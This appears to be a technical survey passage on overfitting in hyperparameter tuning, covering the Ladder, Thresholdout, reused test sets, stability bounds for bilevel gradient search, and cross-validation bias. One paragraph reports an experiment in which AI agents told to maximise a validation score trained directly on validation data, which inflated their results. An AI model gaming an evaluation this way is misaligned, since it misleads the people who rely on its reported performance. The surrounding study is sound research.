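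In exchange, the Ladder gives the developer less information. The best step size in the table is between 0.05 and 0.06, so the Ladder would not report an improvement of three percentage points. The guarantee covers only the best score so far, not the scores of the other candidates. It also assumes that each competitor has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that with M accounts, an error of ε requires data of order M/ε³, up to logarithms, so ten accounts need ten times as much data as one.

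Blum and Hardt also describe a version that sets the step from the data, which avoids choosing η. It releases a score if the improvement exceeds the standard error of the difference between the two candidates' losses. They call this test a heuristic, and their theorem does not cover it. In a simulation with 4,000 labels, it still kept the majority vote's score within the range expected from chance. When they replayed 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle photo-rating competition, the top ten changed only by small swaps in rank.

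Bertran and colleagues had AI agents develop models on eight tasks, from census data to language modelling, with exact scores in some runs and one-bit feedback in others. On all eight tasks, the agents with one-bit feedback did as well or slightly better on fresh data. A likely reason is that the agents were choosing between quite different strategies, and the differences in performance were large enough to show in a single bit.

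### Adding noise: the reusable holdout

Noise in the released scores limits how much any one validation example can affect the search. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, started this line of work with a tool from data privacy. A randomised procedure A is differentially private with parameter γ if, for any two validation sets V and V′ that differ in one example and any set O of outcomes,

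P(A(V) ∈ O) ≤ e^γ · P(A(V′) ∈ O)

A looser form adds a small constant to the right-hand side. The stricter form is a strong stability condition. If the loss is between 0 and 1, changing one validation example changes the selected model's expected loss on any example by at most e^γ − 1. This is validation stability with β = e^γ − 1, so by the theorem of Bao and colleagues the average validation gap is also at most e^γ − 1.

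In an adaptive search, a sequence of procedures that are each stable in the ordinary sense can be unstable as a whole when each reacts to the last. A sequence of differentially private steps remains differentially private, though with a larger parameter. T steps with parameter γ have a combined parameter of at most Tγ, and under the looser definition, which allows a small added constant, the total grows only like √T·γ. For 1,000 steps with γ = 0.001, the simple sum is 1, while the sharper rule gives about 0.17 with an added constant of one in a million. Nothing the developer does with the private outputs afterwards changes the parameter, so the guarantee requires no assumptions about how the developer makes decisions.

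The rate for noisy scores follows from a short calculation. Changing one email moves a validation score by at most 1/m. Adding noise of scale s from a Laplace distribution, which falls off exponentially on both sides, makes each released score private with γ = 1/(ms). Over T scores the total is about √T/(ms), and this limits the overfitting. The noise itself adds an error of about s. The two are equal at

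s = T^(1/4) / √m

Without constants and logarithms, this bound is 0.08 for m = 10,000 and T = 5,000, compared with √(T/m) = 0.71 for exact scores. The argument relies on a sharp link between privacy and overfitting, which *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015) proves.

The developer can also add noise only to the selection, by adding independent Laplace noise of scale s to every score and picking the candidate with the lowest noisy score, without ever seeing the exact scores. If the other candidates' noise is held fixed, a given candidate wins when its own noise falls below some cutoff. Changing one email moves that cutoff by at most 2/m, so the probability of winning changes by a factor of at most e^(2/(ms)). This method therefore has β of about 2/(ms) for any number of candidates, whereas picking the lowest exact score has no useful validation stability. For m = 10,000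 and s = 0.01, β is 0.02. However, the noise may cause the developer to pick a candidate whose score is a few hundredths worse. For a single choice from 20 fixed candidates, that loss outweighs the benefit, because the average gap is at most 0.012 without any noise.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, turned the idea into a procedure called Thresholdout. The developer can use the training data freely and submits each candidate to the procedure, which compares the candidate's average losses on the training and validation data. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.01 plus a little noise, the procedure returns the training average, so the developer learns only that it is close to the validation average. If they differ by more, the procedure returns the validation average with noise added and deducts one from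 a budget B. When the budget runs out, it returns no more results.

The number of candidates may then grow exponentially with m, provided that the number of overfitted ones stays well below m². For T candidates and a tolerated error of τ, the validation data needed are of order

(ln(T/δ)/τ²) × min(B, √B)

where the √B term carries a further logarithm.

The constants in the proof are large. For τ = 0.1, T = 1,000, B = 10 and δ = 0.05, the theorem requires about 17 million validation examples, while releasing exact scores and counting histories requires about 670,000. With 100,000 candidates, the theorem requires 24 million and the other method 92 million. These are sufficient sizes from worst-case proofs. Smaller sets may well be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't justify using them.

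Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient method, including adding noise to the scores, can accurately estimate the risks of more than about m² adaptively chosen candidates from m validation examples. The Ladder avoids this limit by tracking only the best candidate so far, and Thresholdout avoids it by capping the number of candidates that overfit.

### What happened to reused test sets

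By 2019 researchers had been tuning image classifiers against the same public test sets for almost a decade, with none of these protections. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by repeating the original steps for collecting and labelling images. The new CIFAR-10 set had 2,000 images in ten classes, and the new ImageNet set had 10,000 in a thousand. Accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 set than on the original, and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet set.

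Such a drop has three possible sources: adaptation to the old test set, a difference between the old and new distributions, and sampling error, which is about one point on 10,000 images. To separate the first two, Recht and colleagues compared models of different ages. Later models came after more tuning on the same images, so they should have lost more accuracy if reuse had caused the drop, but they lost less. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, and a much older method fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. Each point gained on the old test set corresponded to 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet, and the ranking of the models hardly changed.

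Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and they recovered the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest new images. The comparison is strong evidence against overfitting that grew over time. It would not reveal inflation in accuracy that was the same for every model, though such inflation would not have misled anyone choosing between models.

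Kaggle provides a cleaner test because the organisers score submissions on a public part of the test data during the competition and on a private part afterwards, and the two parts usually come from the same distribution. According to Bertran and colleagues, a 2019 meta-analysis of more than a hundred competitions by Roelofs and colleagues found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) still describes these results as deeply surprising.

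Later experiments found that tuning on the test set has a real but small effect. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models on five image and language tasks. In each run they drew 30 random settings and selected one by validation score and one by test score. The setting selected by test score always does at least as well on the test data, so they measured the size of its advantage. The advantage was statistically significant on every task but often small compared with the variation from redrawing the data split, and the two rules often picked the same model. Rankings of architectures barely changed when every architecture was tuned on the test data. Because the settings were drawn at random, the experiment measures selection from a fixed list and gives little evidence about adaptive search.

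Bertran and colleagues' agents searched adaptively for up to several hundred rounds, using exact validation scores. On all eight tasks, their validation scores stayed close to their scores on fresh data.

### Why real reuse does less harm

Competing models make many of the same mistakes. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet classifiers in pairs and found that both models were right or both wrong on 85% of images on average, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. Because of this overlap, their scores rise and fall together, like those of filters with neighbouring values of λ, and the union bound counts nearly the same failure many times. With 50,000 test images and a tolerance of one percentage point, the union bound covers about 257,000 models fixed in advance. Taking the similarity into account raises that number about fourfold. If some images are easy for every model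 and the errors on the rest are independent, it rises to about 10^8.

Even 10^8 is small compared with the number of possible score histories. With exact scores on 50,000 images, the first two scores allow 2.5 billion possible third candidates. Mania and colleagues prove an adaptive bound that can match the T^(1/4)/√m rate of noisy scores without any noise, but it requires a small set of models such that every candidate the search might have produced resembles one of them. Nobody has measured whether a real search meets this condition. Mania and colleagues found that the models visited by an adaptive architecture search on CIFAR-10 agreed on more than 97% of images.

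Having many classes also limits overfitting. Learning that a label is wrong reveals the right one when there are two classes, but reveals very little when there are a thousand. Feldman and colleagues prove that the number of scores needed to reach a given amount of overfitting grows at least in proportion to the number of classes. Their best attack on ImageNet, which started from the predictions of a good model, gained about three percentage points from 5,000 scores, and an honest developer is unlikely to stumble on such an attack. This explanation doesn't apply to the spam developer, who has only two classes.

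Developers may also ignore most of the feedback they see. Blum and Hardt point out that someone who uses the test set only to check for a clear improvement over the previous best is in effect running the Ladder algorithm.

A related idea is that successful models have short descriptions. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) estimates overfitting from the length of the shortest description that would let an informed expert rebuild the model without having seen any test results. Bertran and colleagues tested this idea by compressing each agent's best strategy into at most 32 tokens (words or word fragments) and giving it to a fresh agent that had the training data but not the validation data. The fresh agent came within 5% of the original's performance, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases. With an empty prompt, the fresh agent only matched the original's first attempt. The formal bound is weak, about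 0.20 for 5,000 validation examples and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, because it treats every possible string of 32 tokens as equally likely. It also covers only the rebuilt model, and it fails if the language model memorised validation data during training.

The same agents overfitted badly when Bertran and colleagues let them read the validation examples and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. Some trained directly on the validation data. In 38 of 102 cases, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on fresh data, and a fresh agent given a 128-token prompt could not reproduce the advantage in any of the 38.

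## Tuning hyperparameters by gradient descent on the validation loss

The searches in the last section use only the score from each training run. If the validation loss varies smoothly with λ, the developer can also work out which way to move λ to lower that loss, take a small step and repeat. This search can adjust thousands or even millions of hyperparameters at once, such as a separate weight for every training email. Because it has no fixed list of candidates to count, Bao and colleagues bound its gap using validation stability.

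### Two nested loops

Researchers call this method bilevel programming, because one optimisation runs inside another. The inner loop trains the model and the outer loop adjusts λ:

1. Start from the same initial weights each time and take J gradient steps on the training loss, using the current λ and a step size η.
2. Compute the trained model's loss on the validation data, or on one validation example drawn at random.
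3. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to λ, and move λ a small distance in the opposite direction.
4. Repeat T times, then return the last λ and the model trained under it.

In step 3, λ affects the validation loss only through the J training steps, so the gradient has to pass back through all of them. Take a spam filter with a single weight w, and write ℓ(w) for its average loss on the training emails. Each training step replaces w with

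w − η(ℓ′(w) + 2λw)

Let D be the derivative of w with respect to λ. It starts at 0, and each training step replaces it with

(1 − η(ℓ″(w) + 2λ))·D − 2ηw

After J steps, multiplying the slope of the validation loss with respect to w by D gives the gradient for λ. Software does the same for any number of weights by storing all J steps. Researchers call this unrolled differentiation, and its memory use grows with J. Implicit differentiation uses less memory. It assumes that training has reached a minimum of the training loss and finds the gradient by solving a system of linear equations.

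The loss must have a useful gradient, and the 0-1 loss is flat almost everywhere, so the developer minimises a smooth substitute such as the logarithmic loss. The guarantees below then apply to the gap in that loss, not directly to the gap in the error rate.

### Why validation stability bounds the average gap

By Bao and colleagues' first theorem, quoted earlier, a tuning procedure with validation stability β has an expected validation gap of at most β in absolute value. The proof swaps a validation example with a fresh one.

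Let V be the validation set, zᵢ one of its m examples and z a fresh example from the same distribution. Write V⁽ⁱ⁾ for the set with zᵢ replaced by z. The expected risk of the selected model is

E[loss(A(S, V), z)]

because z played no part in the selection. Since z and zᵢ are independent draws from one distribution, exchanging them leaves the expectation unchanged, so the expected risk is also

E[loss(A(S, V⁽ⁱ⁾), zᵢ)]

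The expected validation score is the average over i of E[loss(A(S, V), zᵢ)]. Subtracting gives

expected gap = average over i of E[loss(A(S, V⁽ⁱ⁾), zᵢ) − loss(A(S, V), zᵢ)]

V and V⁽ⁱ⁾ differ in one example, so each term is at most β by validation stability. Swapping the two sets in the definition shows that each term is also at least −β.

The theorem holds for any tuning procedure but is useful only if β is small. Picking the lowest score from a list can have β = 1, but gradient descent is less sensitive to replacing one email. If each email's gradient has length at most L, replacing one of m emails changes the average gradient by at most 2L/m, so λ moves to almost the same value.

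### The bound for a gradient search

The second theorem of Bao and colleagues covers a search that draws one validation example at random for each outer step. It treats the loss on an example as a function of λ, with the whole training run included, and uses four quantities:

- The range is the largest possible loss minus the smallest, so the loss must be bounded.
- L limits the slope. Moving λ by a distance d changes the loss on any example by at most L·d.
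- G limits the curvature. Moving λ by d changes the gradient by at most G·d.
- c sets the step sizes. Outer step t has size at most c/t, and c may not exceed range/(2L²).

With q = c(1 − 1/m)G and κ = q/(q + 1), the search has validation stability

β = (2cL²/m) × [ ((T × range/(2cL²))^κ − 1)/κ + 1 ]

The theorem applies to any method of training the model in the inner loop, as long as L and G hold for every random choice made in training.

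The proof runs two searches side by side on validation sets that differ in one email, with the same random draws in both. The searches stay identical until they draw the email that differs. The chance that this happens in the first t₀ steps is at most t₀/m, and the proof then allows the losses to differ by the full range. Otherwise the searches separate later, when the steps are smaller. At each of these later steps, they draw the differing email with probability 1/m, which pushes the two values of λ apart by at most 2L times the step size. On any other draw, the existing distance between them grows by a factor of at most 1 + G times the step size. Adding up these effects gives

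β ≤ t₀ × range/m + (2L²/(mG′)) × ((T/t₀)^(cG′) − 1), with G′ = (1 − 1/m)G

and the theorem follows from choosing t₀ to make this as small as possible.

If the range, L and G are all 1, c = 0.5 and m = T = 1,000, the best t₀ is about 10. The first term is then 0.010 and the second is about 0.018, so β is about 0.028. Random search over 1,000 settings takes the same number of training runs, and its average gap is at most 0.059 by the bound from the section on fixed lists. With G = 10, the best t₀ rises to about 316 and β to about 0.38.

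The table keeps T at 1,000 and varies the amount of validation data.

| Validation examples | Gradient search, G = 1 | Gradient search, G = 10 | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.28 | above 1 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.028 | 0.38 | 0.059 |
| 10,000 | 0.0028 | 0.038 | 0.019 |
| 100,000 | 0.00028 | 0.0038 | 0.0059 |

At fixed T, the gradient bound shrinks like 1/m and the random-search bound like 1/√m, so the gradient bound is lower once there is enough data. That takes about 230 validation examples with G = 1 and about 42,000 with G = 10. As G grows without limit, β approaches T × range/m. This value holds without assuming smoothness, because the chance that the search ever draws the email that differs is at most T/m.

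The small steps also limit how far the search can go. With L = 1 and c = 0.5, the steps add up to a distance of at most 3.7 over 1,000 rounds, so the search cannot reach a good setting that lies further from its starting point. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that steps shrinking like 1/t are a departure from practice. Constant steps are much riskier in the worst case. For a search that uses all the validation data at every step, with constant step size α, they prove

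β = (2L²/(mG)) × ((1 + αG)^T − 1)

With L = G = 1 and m = T = 1,000, a step size of 0.001 gives 0.0034, and a step size of 0.01 gives 42.

### What longer training does to the bound

L and G describe how the trained model's loss responds to λ, and this response depends on the number of training steps. Each step multiplies D by 1 − η(ℓ″(w) + 2λ). If the training loss curves downwards at some point, as a neural network's loss can, this factor may exceed 1, and the effect of a small change in λ then compounds from step to step. More generally, the third theorem of Bao and colleagues shows that if g limits the curvature of the training loss, L grows at most in proportion to (1 + ηg)^J and G at most in proportion to (1 + ηg)^(2J). The theorem assumes bounded sets of weights, hyperparameters and data, and losses with several continuous derivatives. It excludes ReLU networks, because ReLU has a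 kink at zero, but covers networks that use smooth replacements for it.

Bao and colleagues conclude that the gap grows roughly like (1 + ηg)^(2J)/m. That rate assumes c stays fixed as J grows, which eventually violates the condition c ≤ range/(2L²) because L grows with J. Suppose ηg = 0.1, L = 1.1^J and G = 1.1^(2J). At J = 50, L is about 117, so c can be at most 0.000036. With c at that limit, the rise in G and the fall in c cancel, and β is still 0.028 for m = T = 1,000, but λ can travel a total distance of at most 0.032. The theorem therefore guarantees a small gap after long training only if λ barely moves, which rules out outer steps of a practical size.

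Training losses that curve upwards avoid most of this. Bao and colleagues prove that if the training loss is convex and η is small enough, L grows only in proportion to J and the gap in proportion to J². If the loss is strongly convex, meaning its curvature never falls below some positive number, the bound does not grow with J. The spam filter's squared penalty makes its training loss strongly convex whenever λ is positive. In the one-weight case, if w stays between −W and W, then D never exceeds W/λ in size, however long training runs. With W = 1, that limit is 10 for λ = 0.1 and 1,000 for λ = 0.001. The developer therefore needs a lower limit on λ, because the stability the penalty provides disappears as the search moves λ towards zero.

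### The average gap and the gap in a single search

The comparison of 1/m with 1/√m applies to average gaps. Even with λ fixed in advance and β = 0, the score of a filter with a 10% error rate has a standard deviation of about 0.0095 on 1,000 emails. Stability cannot remove this sampling error, so the gap in a single search is at least of order 1/√m.

To get a high-probability bound, Bao and colleagues consider a search with no randomness, which uses all the validation data at each step. Following the method of Bousquet and Elisseeff, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

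gap ≤ β + (2mβ + range) × sqrt(ln(1/δ)/(2m))

This bound is informative only when β is close to 1/m. For β = 0.028, m = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 2.2, which is uninformative because the loss never exceeds 1.

Later theorems reduce this penalty. They concern any algorithm that is uniformly stable in its data, so they apply here once we hold the training set fixed and treat the validation set as the data. Feldman and Vondrák (2018), in *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, proved that the gap is at most of order sqrt((β + 1/m)·ln(1/δ)), and that its average square is at most of order β² + 1/m. A year later, Feldman and Vondrák (2019), in *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate*, reached

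β·ln(m)·ln(m/δ) + sqrt(ln(1/δ)/m)

up to a constant. If β shrinks like 1/√m, this is the ordinary sampling error apart from logarithms. The earlier bounds matched the sampling error only if β shrank like 1/m.

*Sharper bounds for uniformly stable algorithms* (Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy, 2019) improved the upper bound again. *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (2020) then showed that some stable algorithms have a gap of order β + range/√m, so a guarantee that uses only the value of β can't improve on that upper bound by more than logarithmic factors.

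The table gives these bounds for m = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and a loss between 0 and 1. Only the first row has a known constant. The other rows use 1 for the unstated constants, so they show how the bounds compare but are not usable guarantees.

| Result | β = 0.001 | β = 0.028 |
|---|---|---|
| Method of Bousquet and Elisseeff | 0.12 | 2.2 |
| Feldman and Vondrák (2018) | 0.077 | 0.29 |
| Their bound on the average square, with Chebyshev's inequality | 0.14 | 0.19 |
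| Feldman and Vondrák (2019) | 0.12 | 2.0 |
| Order of the lower bound | 0.033 | 0.060 |

The 2019 bound is tighter only on very large validation sets, because the product of its two logarithms is about 68 at m = 1,000. For random search over 1,000 settings, the union bound limits the gap to 0.073 with the same probability, and all its constants are known. So in the worked example, random search has the better guarantee for a single validation set, although gradient search had the smaller average bound (0.028 against 0.059).

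When the search draws validation examples at random, the definition of validation stability averages over those draws. For most validation sets, the high-probability theorems then bound the average gap over the draws. Bounding the gap for a single run would need a further argument about the search's randomness, which Bao and colleagues do not give.

### Few hyperparameters

When there are only a few hyperparameters, the developer can apply the union bound to a finite grid. Suppose λ lies between 0 and 1, L = 1, and the developer fixes the random seed of the training run. With a grid of 500 values spaced 0.002 apart, every λ in the interval is within 0.001 of a grid value, so its risk and its validation score each differ from that value's by at most 0.001. The union bound over the grid at m = 1,000 and δ = 0.05 is 0.070, which limits the gap between risk and validation score to 0.072 for every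 λ in the interval. This holds for any search and any step size, because the bound covers every λ the search could return.

Long training also increases the bound much less here. If L is 117 instead of 1, the imaginary grid must be 117 times finer, but the bound depends only on the logarithm of the number of grid points, and it rises to 0.088.

The method fails when there are many hyperparameters, because each one multiplies the number of grid points. Ten hyperparameters raise the bound from 0.072 to about 0.19. With one hyperparameter per training email, the method gives no useful bound, and the developer has to rely on stability instead.

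### Experiments with many hyperparameters

Bao and colleagues tested their theory on two image tasks. The first was the handwritten-character task from the section on fixed lists, which uses the Omniglot dataset. They chose 100 characters and drew 500 training images, 100 validation images and 1,000 test images. The hyperparameters were the roughly 200,000 weights of a layer that turns each image into 256 features, and the inner loop trained a small network on those features.

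The second task used 2,000 training images, 200 validation images and 1,000 test images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Bao and colleagues gave each training image a wrong label with probability 0.5 and kept the validation labels correct. Each training image had its own hyperparameter, which set its weight in training, so the outer loop could learn to ignore the mislabelled images.

On both tasks, long training combined with a long search overfitted the validation data. On Omniglot with J = 256, the validation loss kept falling while the test loss rose. With J = 1 and a short search, the validation loss stayed high. Once J reached 64, the gap between test and validation loss widened as J increased. On MNIST, lowering the training step size η from 0.3 to 0.1 delayed the overfitting until J = 1,024. Theorem 3 predicts this direction, because the growth factor (1 + ηg)^J needs a larger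 J to reach the same value when η is smaller.

Random search showed no such overfitting on either task, whatever the values of J and T, but its validation loss stayed clearly higher than gradient search's and its test loss was relatively poor. On MNIST, Bao and colleagues also varied the validation set size m from 10 to 1,000 images, using 1,000 random settings. Random search's gap was roughly proportional to 1/√m, as its bound predicts.

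They explain random search's high validation loss with a theorem that gives an upper limit on its gap from the lowest possible loss. For d hyperparameters between 0 and 1, the expected validation loss of the best setting found exceeds the lowest possible loss by at most L√d / T^(1/d). With L = 1 and T = 1,000 settings, this limit is 0.001 for d = 1 and 0.36 for d = 4, and for d = 200,000 it is too large to be useful. An upper limit does not prove that random search must do this badly. The Omniglot result, where 10,000 settings hardly lowered the validation loss, is better evidence.

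In a third experiment, which removed the difference in dimension, Bao and colleagues fitted a curve in two variables with only four hyperparameters, 10 training examples and 2 validation examples. Both methods reached similar validation losses, but the gradient search overfitted more and had the higher test loss. Two validation examples make this a very small test, but the result agrees with the counting argument that random search is the safer method when it can find a low validation loss.

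These experiments support the theory's qualitative predictions more than its numerical bounds. The learning rates for λ were 0.1 on Omniglot and 10 on MNIST, but L and G were not measured, so the theorem's value of β can't be calculated. With 100 validation images and T = 1,000, the bound is 0.28 even in the favourable case where every constant is 1 and c is 0.5.

### Weight decay in each loop

Bao and colleagues then added a squared penalty, or weight decay, to each loop. In the outer loop, the penalty μ pulls the hyperparameters towards zero at every step and replaces G′ with G′ − μ in the exponent κ. In the worked example with G = 1, setting μ = 0.5 lowers β from 0.028 to 0.016. In the inner loop, the penalty ν slows the growth of L from (1 + ηg)^J to (1 + η(g − ν))^J. With ηg = 0.1 and J = 50, setting ν to half of g cuts the growth factor from 117 to about 11.

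In the experiments, with J = 256 on Omniglot and J = 512 on MNIST, either penalty alone reduced overfitting in most cases. A stronger penalty worked better within a range, but a penalty of 0.1 in the inner loop made training unstable. Neither penalty was better on both tasks. Using both was usually slightly worse than using the better one alone. Bao and colleagues attribute this to a higher validation loss when a second penalty is added after one has removed the overfitting.

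A heavy outer penalty improves stability, making β small, by stopping the search from adapting to the validation data, but this also prevents useful adaptation. The penalty pulls the hyperparameters toward zero, so zero should be a sensible default. If the hyperparameters are weights on training images, the developer should choose the scale so that zero means "count this image normally".

### How far the stability bounds could improve

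An upper bound on β might be large because the search is unstable or because the proof is loose. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Lower Bounds of Uniform Stability in Gradient-Based Bilevel Algorithms for Hyperparameter Optimization*, constructed a problem to find out which. Its training and validation losses are quadratic and curve downwards in one direction. Two validation sets differ in a single example, whose input points one way along that direction in the first set and the opposite way in the second. Whenever the search draws that example, the values of λ for the two sets move apart, and every remaining step widens the distance between them.

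The example drives the two copies apart at the same rate as the step-by-step upper bound in the proof of Bao and colleagues. With a constant outer step size c, the upper and lower bounds agree that the distance is of order

(1 + c(1 − 1/m)G)^T / m

where G grows like (1 + ηg)^(2J). The exponential dependence on training length is therefore real in the worst case. Bao and colleagues had offered a one-weight network to show the same thing, but their proof keeps the weight between 0 and 1 while the weight itself grows exponentially, so it covers training only until the weight reaches 1.

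For steps of size c/t, the upper and lower bounds match less closely. Ignoring the factor 1 − 1/m, the distance lies between orders T^(ln(1 + cG))/m and T^(cG)/m. With T = 1,000, the two powers of T are 16 and 32 when cG = 0.5, and about 240,000 and 10^15 when cG = 5. Wang and colleagues point out that the ratio of the bounds is small when c is small, such as 0.01, but the ratio depends on the product cG, and G can be enormous after long training.

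The example drops the assumption of a bounded loss made in the second theorem of Bao and colleagues, so it does not show that the theorem is tight. With a bounded loss and cG = 0.5, the exponent of T in the theorem's bound is 10, less than the 16 in the lower bound. The results are consistent because a bounded loss prevents the two searches from ending with losses as far apart as the example requires. It is still open whether the bound for bounded losses can be improved.

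Wang and colleagues also warn that a lower bound on β is not a lower bound on the gap. The two nearly tied filters from the section on fixed lists, for instance, had β = 1 but a small average gap. The lower-bound example still shows that a much better bound for gradient tuning with constant steps requires either an assumption beyond smoothness or replacing uniform stability with a measure that averages over datasets.

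### Averaging gradients over several splits

The analyses so far fix one split of the data into training and validation examples. In *Understanding the Generalization of Bilevel Programming in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Zhou, Shu and colleagues (2026) let the split vary, and study the error in the gradient for λ. Part of that error comes from stopping training after J steps, and it fades as J grows when the training loss is strongly convex. The rest comes from having a finite sample. They prove that the variance from this source is at most

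2M² × ( (1 + H/μ)²/n + 1/m )

where M limits the slope of the losses, H limits the curvature and μ is now the strong-convexity constant of the training loss. More training steps do not reduce this part. With M = H = μ = 1, n = 800 and m = 200, the bound is 0.02, and the training and validation data contribute equally. With weaker regularisation, μ = 0.01, it is about 25, nearly all of it from the training data. A developer who sees an erratic gradient for λ may therefore need more training data or a stronger penalty, even though λ is fitted to the validation set.

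Zhou and colleagues reduce the variance by splitting the same data U times at random, computing the gradient for λ on each split and moving λ along the average. This multiplies the computation by U, so they also propose an online version that takes only one training step per split before each update of λ. Their theorem divides the variance bound by U. The proof treats the U gradients as independent, but all the splits come from the same N examples. If the sample contains too many newsletters, so does every split. Averaging removes the noise from how the data were divided, but not the noise in the sample.

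Their stability analysis allows the changed example to fall in the training part of some splits and the validation part of others. For outer steps of constant size α they prove

β = (M²/(HN)) × ( (1 + αH(1 + ηH)^J)^T + 1 ) × (1 + ηH)^J

With M = H = 1, N = T = 1,000, α = 0.001 and η = 0.1, this is 0.037 for J = 10 and 5.5 for J = 20. The sharp rise with J probably comes from the proof. Zhou and colleagues assume a strongly convex training loss, and Bao and colleagues had already proved a bound for such losses, with a fixed split and shrinking steps, that does not depend on J. The formula contains N where the earlier bounds contain m, but reusing examples in both roles has a drawback. Every example now influences λ, so the developer needs separate test data to measure the risk.

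In experiments on small public datasets, the online version with five splits had the lowest test loss every time it tuned a single regularisation strength. This covered six regression datasets with ridge regression, which uses a squared penalty, and 14 classification datasets with both logistic regression and support vector machines. With a separate regularisation strength for every weight, the test accuracy of ordinary gradient tuning on a heart-disease dataset fell from 82% at J = 64 to 71% at J = 256, while the online version reached 85%. On other datasets the ordinary method improved with longer training, so J = 64 was not a safe choice either.

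Besides averaging, the online version also updates λ during training, so comparing it with the ordinary method does not isolate the effect of averaging. A cleaner comparison adds averaging to an existing method and changes nothing else. On MNIST images with half the training labels wrong, averaging raised the test accuracy of a simple classifier from 85.1% to 87.6% with one method and from 88.5% to 88.7% with another. However, Zhou and colleagues built the splits by moving training images that the model classified as clean into the validation data, so some of the gain may come from the extra validation images.

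Increasing the number of splits, U, did not always lower the test loss. On a radar dataset (ionosphere), the loss fell as U rose from 1 to 20, then rose as U increased to 160. On the heart-disease data, it fell up to U = 80 and rose at 160. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a bias that grows with U, and recommend 5 or 10 splits. Overlap between the splits would explain why the loss stops falling, but not why it rises again.

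## Cross-validation with stable training algorithms

After K-fold cross-validation, the developer retrains the filter on all N emails, which leaves none for testing it. A guarantee about this final filter therefore has to relate it to the K fold filters, each trained without one fold. Training stability makes this possible because the final filter is trained on only N/K more emails than each fold filter.

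### Deviation and bias

Take one value of λ, fixed in advance, and write n = N(K − 1)/K for the number of emails behind each fold model. The error of the cross-validation score as an estimate of the final model's risk has two parts:

score − R(final model) = deviation + bias

deviation = score − average risk of the fold models

bias = average risk of the fold models − R(final model)

The deviation comes from scoring on a finite sample, and its mean is zero because the score is an unbiased estimate of the fold models' average risk. The bias comes from training on n emails instead of N. Aghbalou, Portier and Sabourin (2023) bound both parts under uniform stability in *On the bias of K-fold cross validation with stable learners*. β_n denotes the training stability at n examples, which they assume does not grow with n, and L denotes the largest absolute value of the loss.

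Hoeffding's inequality does not cover the deviation, because each email serves once for scoring and K − 1 times for training, which makes the N losses dependent. McDiarmid's inequality covers any function of N independent inputs. If replacing the i-th input never changes the function by more than c_i, then

P(function − its mean ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2t² / (c₁² + … + c_N²))

It remains to find how far one replaced email can move the deviation. The email sits in one validation fold, where its own loss changes by at most 2L and carries a weight of 1/N. It also sits in the training sets of the other K − 1 fold models. Replacing it changes the loss of each of those models on any email by at most 2β_n, so the model's score and its risk each move by at most 2β_n, and their difference by at most 4β_n. These models account for a share n/N of the total. Each c_i is therefore at most (4nβ_n + 2L)/N, and with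 probability at least 1 − 2δ

|deviation| ≤ (4nβ_n + 2L) × sqrt(ln(1/δ) / (2N))

For the bias, remove the N − n extra emails one at a time. Taking out the first changes the loss on any new email by at most β_N, taking out the next by at most β_(N−1), and so on, so

|bias| ≤ β_(n+1) + β_(n+2) + … + β_N

For many algorithms β_n is at most C/n for some constant C. The sum is then at most C × ln(N/n), which gives

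|bias| ≤ C × ln(K/(K − 1))

N has dropped out. The bound on the bias is the same for a thousand emails as for a billion.

Suppose C = 2, the value the formula in the first section gives for the regularised filter at λ = 0.25. Suppose also that the loss lies between 0 and 1, N = 10,000 emails, K = 5 and the total failure probability is 0.1. The bias term is 0.446 and the deviation term is 0.122, so the bound is about 0.57. That is nearly useless for a loss in this range, and a million emails would only lower it to 0.46.

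The bias term is the main obstacle here, and a simpler argument gives a better deviation term. Once a fold's training emails are fixed, so is its model, which means Hoeffding's inequality applies to each fold separately. A union bound over the five folds then limits the deviation to 0.034 without any stability assumption. With C = 2, McDiarmid's inequality gives a smaller bound only above about 44 folds.

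### What retraining costs

A developer can avoid the bias by not retraining. If the developer deploys the filter trained on 8,000 emails and uses the other 2,000 only to score it, the filter's risk is within 0.027 of its score with probability 0.9, whatever the training algorithm. If the developer retrains on all 10,000 emails, the score is still that of the earlier filter, and uniform stability with C = 2 guarantees only that the two filters' risks differ by at most 0.446.

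The usual difference is far smaller. Suppose the expected risk after training on n examples is r + b/n, where r is the limit for unlimited data. The expected bias is then

b/n − b/N = b / (N(K − 1))

In least squares regression with 100 inputs and a noise variance of 1, b is roughly 100, so at N = 10,000 and K = 5 the bias is about 0.0025. The standard deviation of the score is about 0.014, because squared noise varies a lot from one example to the next. Under this learning curve, the score overstates the excess risk (the part that more data would remove) by a factor of K/(K − 1), which is 2 for two folds, 1.25 for five and 1.11 for ten.

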